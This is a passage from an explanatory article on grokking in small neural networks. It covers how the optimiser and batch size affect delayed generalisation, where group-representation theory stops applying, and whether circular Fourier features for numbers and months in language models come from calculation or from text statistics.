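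Batch size had an even larger effect on the delay. In the main S5 experiments, each weight update used all the training examples (full-batch training). Jeong and colleagues also trained with mini-batches, making twelve updates per pass through the data, and tried a different optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum.

| Optimiser | Step at which training accuracy reached 100% | Step at which test accuracy reached 95% | The same, restricted to the target subspace |
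|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch AdamW | 390 | 64,050 | 150 |
| Mini-batch AdamW | 15,200 | 19,300 | 260 |
| SGD with momentum | 21,600 | 23,200 | 1,070 |

With mini-batches, the network memorised its training examples and generalised at almost the same time. Counted in weight updates, memorisation came about 39 times later and generalisation about three times sooner, so the delay between them disappeared mostly because memorisation was slower. Counted in passes through the data, memorisation came only about three times later and generalisation about 40 times sooner, so the main reason was faster generalisation.

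The thresholds may exaggerate the change. Jeong and colleagues count a network as having memorised only at 100% training accuracy, but as having generalised at 95% test accuracy. A mini-batch network could get 99% of its training examples right long before it gets all of them right, which would hide most of the delay between memorising and generalising.

Random variation between batches is probably not the reason for the faster generalisation. When Jeong and colleagues added artificial noise to the gradients of full-batch training, the median time to generalise fell from 60,800 steps to only between 45,700 and 50,100. Increasing the noise power a hundredfold changed the time by a factor of only 1.10.

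Jeong and colleagues conclude that the optimiser affects the delay before a network generalises, but not which irreps it ends up using. In support, they show that restricting networks to the target subspace still speeds up generalisation under all three optimisers, and that the accuracy ceiling for an unfaithful set of irreps also holds with mini-batches. But the ceiling must hold mathematically for any optimiser, and the restriction imposes the target subspace instead of letting the network find it in training. Supporting the conclusion would require measuring which irreps unrestricted mini-batch networks use after they generalise.

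### Hidden, approximate and missing groups

All the predictions so far rely on one-hot inputs, where renaming a group element moves a 1 to another position. Suppose a network instead receives photographs of two handwritten digits and has to add them modulo 10. The group still acts on the digits, but adding 1 to a digit does not simply rearrange the pixels or the features that an image network extracts from them.

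Jeong and colleagues show that their construction then no longer applies. The projector may discard information the task requires, and the accuracy ceiling depends on the image network instead of the kernel of the irreps. To find the new ceiling, we group input pairs whose features are identical after projection and count the most common answer in each group. If no two pairs have identical features, the ceiling is 100%, so it doesn't rule anything out.

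Many tasks have little or no symmetry. Tomàs and colleagues point out that in group addition, an invertible transformation of the task connects any two inputs with the same answer. Most datasets don't have this property. For example, no natural group of transformations turns every picture of a 7 into every other picture of a 7.

A network can still generalise on such a task, as Hwang and Park's did on the path of 64 points, which has almost no symmetry. The theorems about irreps give no information about what that network learned.

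Even when a task has a symmetry, a network may not learn it through ordinary training. Perin and Deny (2025), cited by Tomàs and colleagues, argue from work on rotated handwritten digits that conventional networks can't extend a symmetry to new cases unless the architecture already contains it. The success of networks on modular addition seems to conflict with this, but Perin and Deny's theory treats networks as kernel methods, and Mohamadi and colleagues showed that networks have to leave the kernel phase to learn addition.

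### Numbers and months in language models

Hwang and Park note that similar circular structures also appear outside these small networks, in pretrained language models. They cite *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, by Zhou and colleagues (2024), and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025).

The symmetry of modular addition can't fully explain these findings, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. A wave that repeats every ten numbers gives 7, 17 and 27 the same value, so it represents only the last digit. It is useful because we write numbers in base ten, which addition itself doesn't require. To get the whole sum, a model must combine several waves with different periods or estimate the size of the answer separately.

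The training data are also far less even than an operation table. The number 100 appears in text more often than 97, so renaming the numbers would change the data. Huang and Li cite evidence that language models' performance can depend on how often terms occur instead of on the task's structure. A model that adds common numbers more reliably than rare ones does not treat related sums alike, even if its internal features look circular.

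Calendar terms are closer to modular arithmetic. Finding the month that comes five months after October is addition modulo 12. But a circle of months inside a language model could also come from the statistics of ordinary text, without any calculation. Suppose that the number of times two seasons appear near each other depends only on how far apart they are in the year:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
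|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

This table has a rotational symmetry, because moving every season forward by one leaves all the counts unchanged. Its main directions are therefore Fourier waves. Multiplying the table by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) triples the list, while the alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1) stays the same. Setting aside the constant direction and keeping the two strongest remaining directions places the seasons at the corners of a square in the correct order.

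A model that compresses such statistics could therefore arrange the seasons in a circle without having to add them. The symmetry here is in the text, not in an operation the model performs. In real text it would be only approximate, since December has more holidays than most months and "may" is also a common verb.

To test whether a model calculates with such a circle, we could rotate its internal representation of October by the angle for three months and ask again which month comes five months after October. If the answer changes from March to June, the model uses the circle for the calculation. As a control, we should make an equally large change in an unrelated direction, as in the experiments on S5.
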